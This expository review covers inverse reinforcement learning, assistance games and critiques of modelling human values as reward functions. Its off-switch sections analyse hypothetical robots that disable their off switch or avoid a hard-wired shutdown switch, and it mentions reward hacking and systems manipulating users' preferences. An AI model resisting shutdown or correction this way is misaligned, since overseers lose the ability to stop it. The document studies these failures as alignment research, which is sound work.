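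Their alternative is the assistance game, which they call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a robot act in the same environment and both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state and a_H and a_R are their actions. The parameter θ describes what the person cares about, such as how much each feature of the world counts. The person knows θ from the start. The robot starts with only a prior, a probability for each possible θ, and updates it as it watches the person act. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards. Because the players share a reward, both benefit when the person teaches and the robot learns, so nobody has to add teaching or learning as a separate goal.

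A small example in the paper shows why performing a task as well as possible isn't always the best way to teach it. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot starts by treating every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

If θ is 0.49, an expert who considers only the first two items makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that θ is below 0.5, acts on the average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, those two items are worth only 1, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on the first two items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Making one of each leads to a total value of 51 whatever θ is, while making two staples leads to a total of 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ). Making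 one of each is therefore better whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55, though an expert who considers only the first two items would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then compared the two kinds of demonstration in a simulated navigation task. For the first half of the task, a demonstrator steered a robot around a grid. For the second half, the robot started from a random square and acted alone, using a reward it had inferred by maximum entropy IRL. The true reward was a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features, and they tested 500 randomly drawn sets of weights. The expert demonstrator maximized reward. The instructive demonstrator gave up some reward to bring the feature totals along its path closer to those the robot would expect from the true weights. In one grid with two good areas, the expert went straight to the better one and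 stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that area was. The instructive demonstrator visited both areas.

The instructive demonstrations led to better results on all three measures, including regret, which is the reward the robot loses by not knowing the true weights. The differences are very unlikely to be due to chance (all F > 962, p < 0.0001), but these statistics don't measure how large the improvement was. The two measures of how closely the inferred reward matched the true one improved more with 3 features than with 10. Regret was also lowest when the robot expected a moderately noisy demonstrator. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that expects perfection can't distinguish between the many rewards that predict the same path.

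### How people teach

Both demonstrators in that experiment were programs, and the instructive one knew how the robot would learn. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, a study that first appeared in 2016, tested whether people teach in a similar way. Their model of a teacher is

P(path | reward) ∝ P(observer infers the reward | path)^α,

where a higher α means a more careful teacher. Their illustration is a lesson on even numbers. A teacher could give 2, 18 and 202 as examples, or give 2 three times. Both lists are correct, and a random draw is as likely to produce one as the other, but a learner who saw only 2s might think that "even" means "two".

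In the first experiment, 60 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The others earned a bonus based on how well a partner who had seen only their moves then did the task. The people showing a partner what to do took the more revealing route, which pointed away from the other goals early on, an average of 1.82 times per goal, compared with 1.05 for those just doing the task. They did this even though any path that ends at the goal identifies it.

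A second experiment, with another 60 people, used orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, while white tiles were always safe. People doing the task took efficient routes. People demonstrating it lingered on safe coloured tiles when white ones were available, and went back and forth across the border between two safe colours. On average, they returned to earlier squares 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for people doing the task. The two groups won about the same number of points.

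Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of paths to a standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that the demonstrator is only doing the task. It recovered the true reward better from the showing. This is encouraging for users of such algorithms, but the researchers had allowed only the goal tile to have a positive reward. The algorithm could therefore infer at most that purple tiles were harmless, which was correct. Without that limit, it could have taken someone's pacing over purple tiles as evidence that they enjoyed those tiles.

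### Other kinds of evidence

If a demonstration is evidence because a person chose it over the alternatives, the same should be true of anything else a person chooses. Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan developed this idea in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020). They extended Boltzmann rationality to cover many kinds of feedback with one formula:

P(choice | reward) ∝ exp(β × expected reward of the behaviour that the choice stands for).

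A higher β means fewer mistakes. To use the formula, a designer has to specify the person's options and the behaviour each one stands for.

| Evidence | Options | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | every path the person could have taken | the path itself |
| Comparison | two recorded paths | the preferred path |
| Correction | every push on the robot's arm | the path after the push |
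| Off switch | press it or leave it | stopping or carrying on |
| Written reward | every reward the designer could have written | the behaviour it produces in training |

Suppose a robot carries coffee past a laptop. Taking a detour lowers the owner's reward by 1. Passing close to the laptop lowers it by 3 if the owner minds and by 0 if not, and the robot considers these equally likely. With β = 1, an owner who minds takes the detour 88% of the time and one who doesn't takes it 27% of the time. One demonstration of the detour therefore raises the probability that the owner minds from 50% to 77%. If the owner later watches recordings of both routes and prefers the detour, the same calculation raises it to 91%. The robot can combine different kinds of evidence because it can assign each a probability given the reward.

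*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) had already named the problem in the last row of the table. Its method treats a hand-written reward as evidence about the true one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the underlying assumption that designers are likely to pick a reward if it leads to truly good behaviour in the training environment. This assumption does not cover other environments. Many of the rewards in Booth and colleagues' study, for instance, worked in one layout and failed in another. An ordinary agent would follow such a reward in both layouts, whereas an agent using inverse reward design would treat it as a guide only to the first.

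Suppose a designer tests a delivery robot on roads and grass and doesn't think about ice. The written reward gives ice a value of 0. Because the robot never encountered ice in training, a true reward in which ice is harmless explains that choice as well as one in which ice is disastrous. The robot therefore stays uncertain about ice and can plan a route around it. It needs a separate rule to be this cautious, because an agent that can learn nothing more does best, on average, by acting on the mean of the possible rewards, as the robot did with the staples. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the written reward, decreased in experiments with the method. However, a cautious robot also avoids harmless new things unless it can ask about them.

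### The off-switch game

The best-known argument for uncertainty concerns a robot that can disable its own off switch. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable the switch, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the robot three options: carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait while a person decides whether to press the switch.

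Suppose the robot gives its plan a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −5. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A rational person who knows the plan's value will allow it if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting for the person to decide is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The extra 2 is the average harm the person prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad.

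The switch is useful to the robot only because the person's decision carries information. If lightning pressed the switch at random with probability p, waiting would have an expected value of 4(1 − p), so the robot would do better to go ahead.

People fall somewhere between the two. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 6(1 − e) − 2e, or 6 − 8e, which beats going ahead only when e is below 25%. A more confident robot tolerates fewer mistakes. If it is 95% sure that the plan is good, the limit drops to about 2.6%. The paper's own example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where a big red off switch would be a bad idea. When the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

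σ² × (how sharply the person's decision responds to the plan's value, on average) − |μ| × (the probability that the person overrules the robot).

A designer can't just make σ² very large, because in simulations the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Making the robot defer also reduced its usefulness more when it had more options. The game leaves out other sources of information, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with one might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

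### When the robot's model is wrong

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives many orders in succession from a person. With a correct model, a robot that infers the person's preferences does at least as well as one that always obeys, and better if the person makes mistakes. But it gains this advantage only by disobeying, and eventually it follows an order only when the order is the best one.

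The results change when the robot's model is wrong. In simulations with 10 features that mattered to the person, a robot that was missing some of them disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than the blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards too many features. They also propose a check in which the robot obeys the first ten orders while calculating what it would have done if each had been the first order it ever received. A robot that has the right features and picks the reward that makes the order most probable should nearly always agree with the person. If the robot often disagrees, it obeys from then on. This check raised the reward of robots with missing features without lowering the reward of the others.

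In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey (2017) doubts that any such check is enough. He imagines a robot whose software treats two different actions as one. The robot sees the person perform "the action" every time, predicts this perfectly and passes the check. It then always performs the wrong one of the two, so if the right one was shutting down, nobody can turn it off.

Carey's main example is a programming error. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on the person's θ. In one robot in ten, a wrong sign turns the −50 into +54. The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever it learns about θ, because it calculates that the action is worth at least 2. The result is a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, or 2.5 on average. The other 95% can't make up for this, because no outcome is actually worth more than 2.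 An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, since the faulty robot expects to lose by obeying. The theorem about waiting assumes that the robot's probabilities are right, so it still holds.

A hard-wired switch that overrides the robot's decision helps. The person can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, for an average of 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the places where the switch works, the faulty one will. Giving robots a large reward for shutting down makes the sound ones switch themselves off too. Giving them exactly the reward they would otherwise expect works if avoiding the switch lowers their reward, but fails if avoiding it raises their reward even slightly. Carey wants a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, and thinks it feasible to describe such a system as an assistance game. It is reasonable to use uncertainty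 to handle the doubts that the designers anticipated and the module to cover some of the rest.

A more recent reply, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), deals with bad priors. In their example, a person and a robot are building with blocks, and two blocks already stand in a stack. A wide shape needs two more at the side, and a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. A person who wants the wide shape places a block at the side. A literal robot reasons that someone who wanted the tall shape would have done the same half the time. If it began more than two-thirds sure of the tall shape, it still favours that shape and completes it. Placing the block on top would only confirm the error, so the person has no way to correct the robot.

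A robot reasons differently if it expects people to teach. Someone who wanted the tall shape would have put the block on top, because that leaves no doubt and doesn't make them worse off. A block at the side must therefore mean the wide shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning solves the game exactly if every goal has its own signal and no signal leaves the person worse off.

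They suggest that such a robot is easier to control even if its model of the person is inaccurate, but their example gives some reason for doubt. Suppose a robot starts 80% sure that the person wants the tall shape, and this prior is accurate. If people teach, the robot that expects teaching always builds the right shape, while the literal robot is right 80% of the time. If people just build, half of those who want the tall shape will start at the side, and the robot that expects teaching will be right only 60% of the time. The method also can't help with a goal that is missing from the robot's list, or with Carey's wrong sign.

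### Recent tests

For years, assistance games were too hard to solve except in toy problems, because the robot has to plan for everything it might learn. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduced the computation needed for exact solutions and dropped the requirement that the person be rational. In the larger problems this made solvable, teaching emerged without anyone programming it in.

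Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues went much further with *AssistanceZero* (2025). Their assistant helps someone build a structure in the video game Minecraft without being told which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures it is. It extends AlphaZero, the board-game program, with a neural network that predicts the person's actions and the reward, so that it can plan while the goal is still uncertain. It did better than standard reinforcement learning and imitation, and in a study with real players it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish. This largely answers the complaint that assistance games are only a theory. However, many of the things people want help with don't have a definite finished form, as a building does.

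A robot can also ask for the demonstrations it needs. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from the observation that people can't attend to everything at once. Someone who shows a robot how to carry a cup may keep the cup upright every time but pass a laptop at varying distances, either because they don't care about the laptop or because they are concentrating on the cup. The robot looks for features that vary more across the demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. It then names the feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations. In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five extra ones, this method generally recovered the reward faster than asking about features at random.

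Merker and colleagues also ran a study in which 12 people guided a real robot arm. Each person gave extra demonstrations with no guidance, after watching the robot's current attempt, and after the robot named the uncertain feature. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reward achieved rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, and fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after the robot's attempt. The learning rule also differed when the robot named the feature, counting the new demonstrations as strong evidence about that feature and weak evidence about the others. Without this change to the rule, the reward fell by 0.017 even when the robot named the feature. When they used the changed rule in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from knowing what the demonstrator was attending to. Naming the feature didn't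 measurably reduce people's workload, and only five of the 12 preferred it.

### What the approach still assumes

An assistance game needs a prior over what the person might want, and evidence cannot raise the probability of a possibility that starts at zero. Researchers now often get the prior from a language model. In some simulations, Merker and colleagues had one choose the features that people would care about. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) had a vision-language model propose short programs describing what a demonstrator might be trying to do, then scored each by how sensible it made the demonstration look. Their robot succeeded 34 percentage points more often than systems that planned without this scoring when given one demonstration, and 28 points more often when given three. Such a prior covers far more possibilities than a hand-written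 list of features, but nobody can guarantee that it includes the right one.

The robot also needs a roughly correct model of how people's actions depend on what they want, which is a large problem in itself. The game also assumes that the person knows θ at the start and that θ never changes, so it can't represent someone who works out what they want along the way, or whose tastes change because of what the robot does. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, makes the more basic objection that assuming human values take the form of a utility function is already taking a position on what values are, one that Spizzirri thinks is false.

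## The case that human purposes are not a reward function

In an assistance game, the robot is unsure which reward function a person has, but its designers assume that the person has one. Some economists, philosophers and AI researchers think this assumption is mistaken. People act out of duty, habit and loyalty as well as desire, and they can often say why. The critics doubt that a number inferred from behaviour captures those reasons, or that a machine should pursue the number even if it did. Their objection does not depend on some values being impossible to compare.

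### What a choice leaves out

Economists often infer people's preferences from their choices, and call these revealed preferences. The economist Amartya Sen attacked this practice in the 1970s, most famously in the essay "Rational Fools" (1977), which separates sympathy from commitment. Someone who helps a stranger because the stranger's pain upsets them acts from sympathy, and feels better for helping. People act from commitment when they aren't upset but help because they think the suffering is wrong, which may leave them worse off.

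A utility function could still describe the committed person's choices, but it would no longer measure how well off they are. If someone visits a difficult uncle every Sunday out of duty, a robot may assume they enjoy the visits and offer to arrange more. Habits cause a similar problem, as when a rat keeps running to where the water used to be. Abel and Ho also note that a desire may never affect behaviour.

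Suppose a carer wakes an elderly woman at eight every morning and helps her wash and dress. On one morning in 30, the woman has had bad news and asks to stay in bed, and the carer lets her. A machine learning the job by watching records only whether the routine took place. Under Boltzmann rationality, odds of 29 to 1 mean that the routine has a reward about 3.4 (log 29) higher than skipping it. The model treats the carer's considered decision as a random lapse and predicts one about once a month.

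A designer could add a feature for whether the woman is upset, but the inferred reward might then favour leaving her in bed on any morning when she is. Suppose she is upset again the next week but wants to be up by eight because her daughter is visiting. The machine would leave her in bed, but the carer would get her up, because the carer made the earlier exception at her request.

Adding a feature for what the woman asks for would also fix this, so the example doesn't rule out a reward that fits the carer. But the designer has to know the carer's reason to choose the right feature, and the easiest way to learn it is to ask.

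### Preferences and the reasons behind them

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call preference a thin concept, because it conveys only that one option is better than another. Honesty, health and humour are thick concepts, which both describe something and evaluate it. People construct their preferences from values like these, so a machine that learns only the preferences has little basis for judging a new option.

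They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. The person first evaluates the options by each value separately. For example, the carer might judge that washing now is better for hygiene and that waiting is more respectful. The person then weighs these judgements against each other given the situation, if they can be weighed at all, and finally acts on the result. Ordinary IRL merges the first two stages into one number, which it infers from the action.

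The natural reply is to treat each value as a feature and give it a weight in the reward function, as Abbeel and Ng did for driving in 2004. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that many values, unlike speed, are not observable features. Judging whether a research paper is novel requires comparing it with everything published before, and judging whether an action is helpful requires working out what the other person was trying to do. Such features are hard to compute, but a reward function could still use them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that language models may approximate many of these concepts, which makes the reply more plausible than it was in 2004.

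*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) defines values as the criteria people use in choosing, when those criteria are not just a means to something else. Researchers can work with this definition because they can ask someone about a choice they made and which criteria lay behind it.

Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, tested whether such explanations help. In one example, a user sends a nonsense message about having "a flurk in my glooben", and an annotator prefers the longer of two polite replies asking for clarification. The annotator wrote that the shorter reply, which asked the user to rephrase in English, seemed dismissive and a little snarky. Without that explanation, one might guess that the annotator wanted more detail.

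Bell and colleagues produced two lists of ten principles for language models. They inferred the first from annotators' choices alone. For the second, they used the annotators' written reasons and a separate survey of how people think AI should behave. Of 51 people who compared the lists, 41 personally preferred the second, and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. The researchers also trained a small language model on each list and gave both models 100 hostile prompts. They coded the responses themselves and found harmful or violent suggestions in 37% of those from the model trained on the first list and 11% of those from the other model.

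These results don't show how much the reasons contributed, because half of the second list came from a survey that the first method never used. Another 50 people rated the principles one at a time and showed no significant preference for either list. The survey data also show that learning from choices can miss values people hold. Words related to safety appeared in 10.7% of the survey answers but only 2.5% of the annotators' reasons. Bell and colleagues explain that a value seldom comes up in people's choices if the model already respects it. Similarly, a machine would learn nothing about what to do in a fire from 30 quiet mornings with the carer.

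### From what people do to what a machine should do

Even a perfect account of someone's preferences would leave open whether a machine should satisfy them. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six things designers might want a machine to follow.

| Target | What the machine does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what the user literally says | King Midas got exactly what he asked for |
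| Intentions | what the user means | the user may be misinformed or mean harm |
| Revealed preferences | what the user's behaviour suggests | people make bad choices and adapt to bad conditions |
| Informed preferences | what the user would want if rational and informed | a well-informed person can still want to do harm |
| Interests | what is best for the user | stealing may be in the user's interest |
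| Values | what it morally ought to do, as a person or society sees it | people disagree about values and about who should choose them |

Standard IRL aims to learn revealed preferences. Gabriel's most troubling objection to this aim, also from Sen, is that people with few opportunities may learn to want less. If a resident of a badly run care home has given up asking to go outside, a machine that learns from her behaviour will infer that she likes staying in. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for reliable alignment.

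The usual way to defend the approach is to have the machine aim for people's informed preferences, meaning what they would choose with full information and no errors of reasoning. Gabriel accepts that this would remove many mistakes, but points out that the designer then has to correct the observed preferences, and behaviour alone doesn't determine how. Some philosophers would go further and count certain aims as irrational in themselves, such as devoting one's life to counting blades of grass, but they disagree about which aims those are.

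These difficulties stem from a principle usually credited to David Hume, that facts alone never imply what ought to be done. Gabriel infers that AI can't become ethical just by learning from people's choices, because the people could be wrong. Someone still has to decide whose behaviour is worth learning from. Spizzirri adds that the same choice might express a deep commitment, a whim, conformity, a misunderstanding, or an attempt to influence what the AI does later. He argues that no amount of further behavioural data would settle what ought to be chosen.

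Spizzirri conflates the factual question of why the carer let the woman stay in bed with the moral question of whether the carer was right. More evidence would help to answer the factual question. We could ask the carer, or see whether the same thing happens when a manager is watching. Hume's principle applies to the moral question, but it applies equally to a survey of people's moral opinions, which also yields only facts about what they think. The principle therefore gives no reason to learn norms rather than rewards. A designer who picks an excellent carer as the demonstrator has already made a moral judgement, and IRL can build on that.

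### Preferences that change

Informed preferences work best when people change their minds because they have learned something. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies other kinds of change. The co-authors include Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan, two of the researchers behind assistance games. In one example, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. No further fact about Alice's preferences determines which request the assistant should follow.

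Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process by letting the reward depend on the person's current state of mind, which the machine's actions can change. In their main example, the machine can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, but seeing them would make him a believer who wants more. The first showing has a reward of −100 by his original standards, and each later one has +100 by his new standards.

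If the designer adds up rewards as Bob would judge them at the time, showing him conspiracy theories three times scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and the best policy is to make him a believer. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to get clicks come closest to this objective. If the designer instead judges every step by Bob's initial standards, the system leaves him alone. But if Bob had started as a believer, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories, even though he would lose interest if it stopped.

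Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives of this sort. Each either encouraged influence that people might object to or was so restrictive that the machine could do nothing in many settings. The usual remedy of enlarging the state doesn't help, because even if the state includes Bob's beliefs, so that any of the eight objectives can be written as an ordinary reward, the designer still has to choose one.

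The rewards alone don't determine that decision either, as Carroll and colleagues show by changing the story and keeping the mathematics. Suppose the system offers Bob piano lessons, which he hates at first and later loves. The rewards could be exactly the same, yet many people would now approve of the influence. The examples show that even a complete record of someone's rewards over time can be insufficient to determine what a machine should do. Because they are artificial, they don't show how often real systems manipulate people.

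A change in circumstances can also alter what a preference or rule means. Spizzirri imagines an assistant that must get a user's consent before doing anything important. Its designers take consent to mean explicit approval. Over the years, the user grows fond of the assistant and approves things they would once have refused. The assistant has followed the rule, but it is no longer clear that the user consents freely. Spizzirri objects to specifications that nobody can revise, but accepts that a fixed one is often adequate for a limited tool under supervision.

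### Norms suited to a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that machines should follow norms suited to their role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A machine in a care home would follow the standards of good care, such as asking before touching anyone. As part of that job, it would still need to learn what each resident likes. For a general-purpose assistant, they suggest the ideal of a good human assistant, who would admit to being unsure what the user wants and leave the hardest choices to the user. The assistant would let the user's values develop without manipulating them, and would refuse to hurt other people on the user's behalf.

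Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that developers already train language models on something like norms. The people who compare a model's answers usually judge whether the answers are helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than reporting what they would personally enjoy. Developers then train a reward on those judgements. So a machine can follow norms and still maximise a learned number, which narrows the dispute to what the number should measure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not object to learning a person's reward for a narrow task like buying groceries, where people are willing to trade quality against price.

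A defender of rewards can also write norms as constraints, as in the problems that Szepesvári studied. Gabriel notes that the designer must then specify the constraints fully in advance, and that the algorithms respect them only approximately. Specifying them fully is the harder problem. In a care home, even a sensible-looking rule such as "Never wash someone who refuses" could leave a resident with dementia unwashed for a month if they refused every day. A good carer would try again later or ask a colleague whom the resident trusts. A machine that follows role-based norms faces the same problem, because it too has to interpret the rule.

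Norms can also be bad. A care home might get all its residents up at eight because it suits the staff. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that many social norms are oppressive, and rely on agreement among everyone affected to produce better ones. Gabriel similarly wants fair ways of choosing principles, since people will go on disagreeing about morality. Both proposals replace the problem of inferring one person's reward with that of getting many people to agree.

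A machine that works in several roles raises a further difficulty. Suppose an assistant can earn a reward of 10 for a shopping list but only 4 for tax advice. If it maximises its total reward, it has an incentive to steer the user away from taxes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would remove this incentive by designing the assistant so that it doesn't rank a day of shopping lists against a day of tax advice, but still tries to do well at whichever the user chooses. They say it is unclear how to build such an assistant at scale.

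### Learning value systems from behaviour

The best defence of inferred rewards is that they could help a machine serve someone by predicting what that person would choose in new circumstances, even if the rewards describe nothing in the person's head. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) take this view in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They give each value its own reward and describe a person's value system by the weights on those rewards. Their method first learns what each value means from comparisons between courses of action, then uses IRL to estimate the weights.

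They tested it on simulated agents. In a firefighting task with two values, the learned model correctly predicted more than 99% of the time which of two courses of action an agent would prefer. In a second task, agents drove through part of Shanghai's road network and gave different weights to sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The method reproduced their routes perfectly but sometimes got their values wrong. One agent's weights were 0, 0.33 and 0.67, but the method learned 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45, because driving on faster roads also used less fuel and many combinations of weights led to the same routes.

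This error would matter if the faster route used much more fuel. Suppose two routes are equally comfortable, and the slower one takes one extra unit of time, in the study's units. The learned weights favour the slower route if it saves more than about three units of fuel, since 0.45/0.15 = 3. The real agent doesn't care about fuel and would never take the slower route.

The agents were also programs that maximised a weighted sum, so their behaviour can't show whether people do the same. The model represents norms only through their consequences, such as the risk of punishment, and has no separate way to represent Sen's committed person, who keeps a rule even when nobody is watching.

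Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, had already applied a related method to real people, using data on 388 Swiss train travellers who had each chosen between two routes nine times. The researchers assumed that the travellers' values were time, cost and comfort. A single set of weights for everyone matched 80.7% of the choices, and sorting the travellers into three groups raised this to 84.5%. About 262 travellers put comfort first, 88 put time first and 38 put cost first.

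The labels need some caution, because "comfort" may include other things that helped to predict the choices. The researchers defined a route as more comfortable if it had fewer changes and more frequent trains, but the definition didn't cover routes that were better on only one of these, which was 28% of cases. Those comparisons were left to the model. For one group, nearly all the weight went to comfort, and the researchers suspect that this was a result of leaving those cases open.

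The groups also differed in why people were travelling. Business trips made up 23% of the time-first group, compared with 9% of the whole sample. Business travellers may value time more than other people do. Or they may have chosen as they did because they had a meeting to get to and an employer paying for the ticket, and would choose differently on holiday. In that case, the weights only describe how they choose on business trips.

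Peter Vamplew, whose case against scalar rewards came up earlier, co-wrote *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on tasks that involve a sequence of decisions. Like Pitis, they worry that a reward can pick out the best behaviour but rank the rest wrongly. In their method, people therefore compare courses of action, both overall and by each value.

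### Evidence that could decide the question

Researchers could extend the train study by asking the same people to choose routes for a business trip, a holiday and a journey with an elderly parent. If weights learned from one kind of trip predicted choices on the others, that would support the idea of a stable personal reward, whereas weights that changed with the trip would support Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' view that preferences depend on roles. A defender of the stable reward could then add the trip's purpose to the state, but the reward would have to predict choices on a new kind of trip without changing the state again.

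Bell and colleagues' experiment would be more informative if both methods learned from the same choices and only one had access to the reasons. Participants could then judge each system's behavior in unfamiliar situations, as well as the principles behind it. If the reasons made no difference in those situations, the critics' claim that choices leave out something essential would matter much less in practice.

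Changing preferences are harder to test. Researchers could ask people, before and after months of using an assistant, whether they approve of its influence on them. If the two answers agree, a designer can use them as a guide. If Alice objects at the start and approves at the end, the designer would still have to choose between her two answers, even if the study measured the disagreement accurately.

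## Do demonstrations single out one reward?

The critics in the last section doubt that people have a reward for a machine to find. Suppose that one person does have a single fixed reward, and acts on it exactly as the learner's behavioural model assumes. Suppose also that the learner can watch this person for an unlimited time, and so knows their policy perfectly. The reward is identifiable if it is the only one that fits this policy, but usually many rewards fit.

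If the learner assumes only that the person acts optimally, even a reward of 0 for everything fits, as it did in Ng and Russell's linear programme.

Ruling out zero doesn't leave a single answer. Suppose a nurse can drive straight to the hospital, or take a bus to a café and walk to the hospital from there. The nurse always takes the bus. Let d be the reward for driving, b the reward for riding the bus, and c the reward for the stop at the café, which comes one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, all we can conclude is that

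b + 0.9c ≥ d.

The rewards that satisfy this condition form the feasible reward set. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) define it in general as the rewards under which the demonstrator's expected return is the highest possible. The nurse's set includes the reward of someone who loves coffee and the reward of someone who hates driving. Watching the nurse for another thousand mornings wouldn't shrink the set, because we already know what the nurse does.

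### Potential shaping

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a way to change a reward without ever changing the best policy. The method, potential shaping, assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state. A step from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted extras add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

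The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens between each later pair of neighbouring brackets. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. The first term shrinks towards zero as n grows, so every policy that starts in s₀ loses exactly Φ(s₀), and the ranking of these policies stays the same. The h terms in adversarial IRL have this form.

Adding a constant c to every reward in an endless task is a special case, with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state. In a task that ends, the final state must have a potential of 0, or the extras won't cancel. This rules out the constant potential, which is why adding 2 to the reward for every step in the maze changed the best policy.

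Suppose the nurse's true rewards are 1 for driving, 0 for the bus and 2 for the café. If we give the café a potential of 2 and the other two states a potential of 0, the reward for the bus rises by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, to 1.8, and the reward for the café falls by 2, to 0. The nurse now appears to like the bus rather than coffee.

| | Likes coffee | Likes the bus |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1 | 1 |
| Riding the bus | 0 | 1.8 |
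| Stopping at the café, one step later | 2 | 0 |
| Total by bus | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Total by bus if it skips the café | 0 | 1.8 |

The two rewards predict the same behaviour as long as the bus stops at the café. Now suppose the bus company drops the stop, changing one transition so that the bus goes straight to the hospital. The coffee lover should now drive, for a reward of 1, while the bus lover should still take the bus. A learner that had inferred the bus lover's reward from a coffee lover's behaviour would put the coffee lover on the bus, which no longer stops at the café.

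The shaping terms stopped cancelling because the learner had attached the extra 1.8 to taking the bus. That 1.8 was 0.9 times the café's potential, so it should have disappeared along with the stop. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that shaping is harmless in every environment if the reward also depends on the next state and the extra rewards follow the shaping formula for every possible step. But nobody could ride the bus straight to the hospital during the demonstrations, so the data don't constrain the reward for that step.

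A small change in the discount factor can cause a similar problem. Skalse and Abate show this with the same layout of three states. If we give the café a potential of 100, the bus ride earns 90 and the café stop earns −98. At a discount factor of 0.9, the total is still 90 − 88.2 = 1.8. At 0.91 it drops to about 0.8, so driving becomes the better choice, even though a more patient nurse should like the café trip slightly more under the true reward. Since the potential can be as large as we like, even a tiny change in the discount factor can cause this kind of error.

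### What each behavioural model leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly which rewards remain possible under the common behavioural models. The table also draws on Skalse and Abate, who extended the analysis.

| Behavioural model | Rewards that unlimited data leave open | What any of these rewards gets right in the same environment |
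|---|---|---|
| Optimal, but may ignore some equally good actions | all that make the observed actions optimal, including 0 everywhere | nothing for certain |
| Optimal, and sometimes takes each of the best actions | all with the same best actions in every state | the best policies |
| Boltzmann rationality | all that differ from the true reward by shaping or redistribution | the ranking of all policies |
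| Maximum causal entropy | the same as for Boltzmann rationality | the ranking of all policies |

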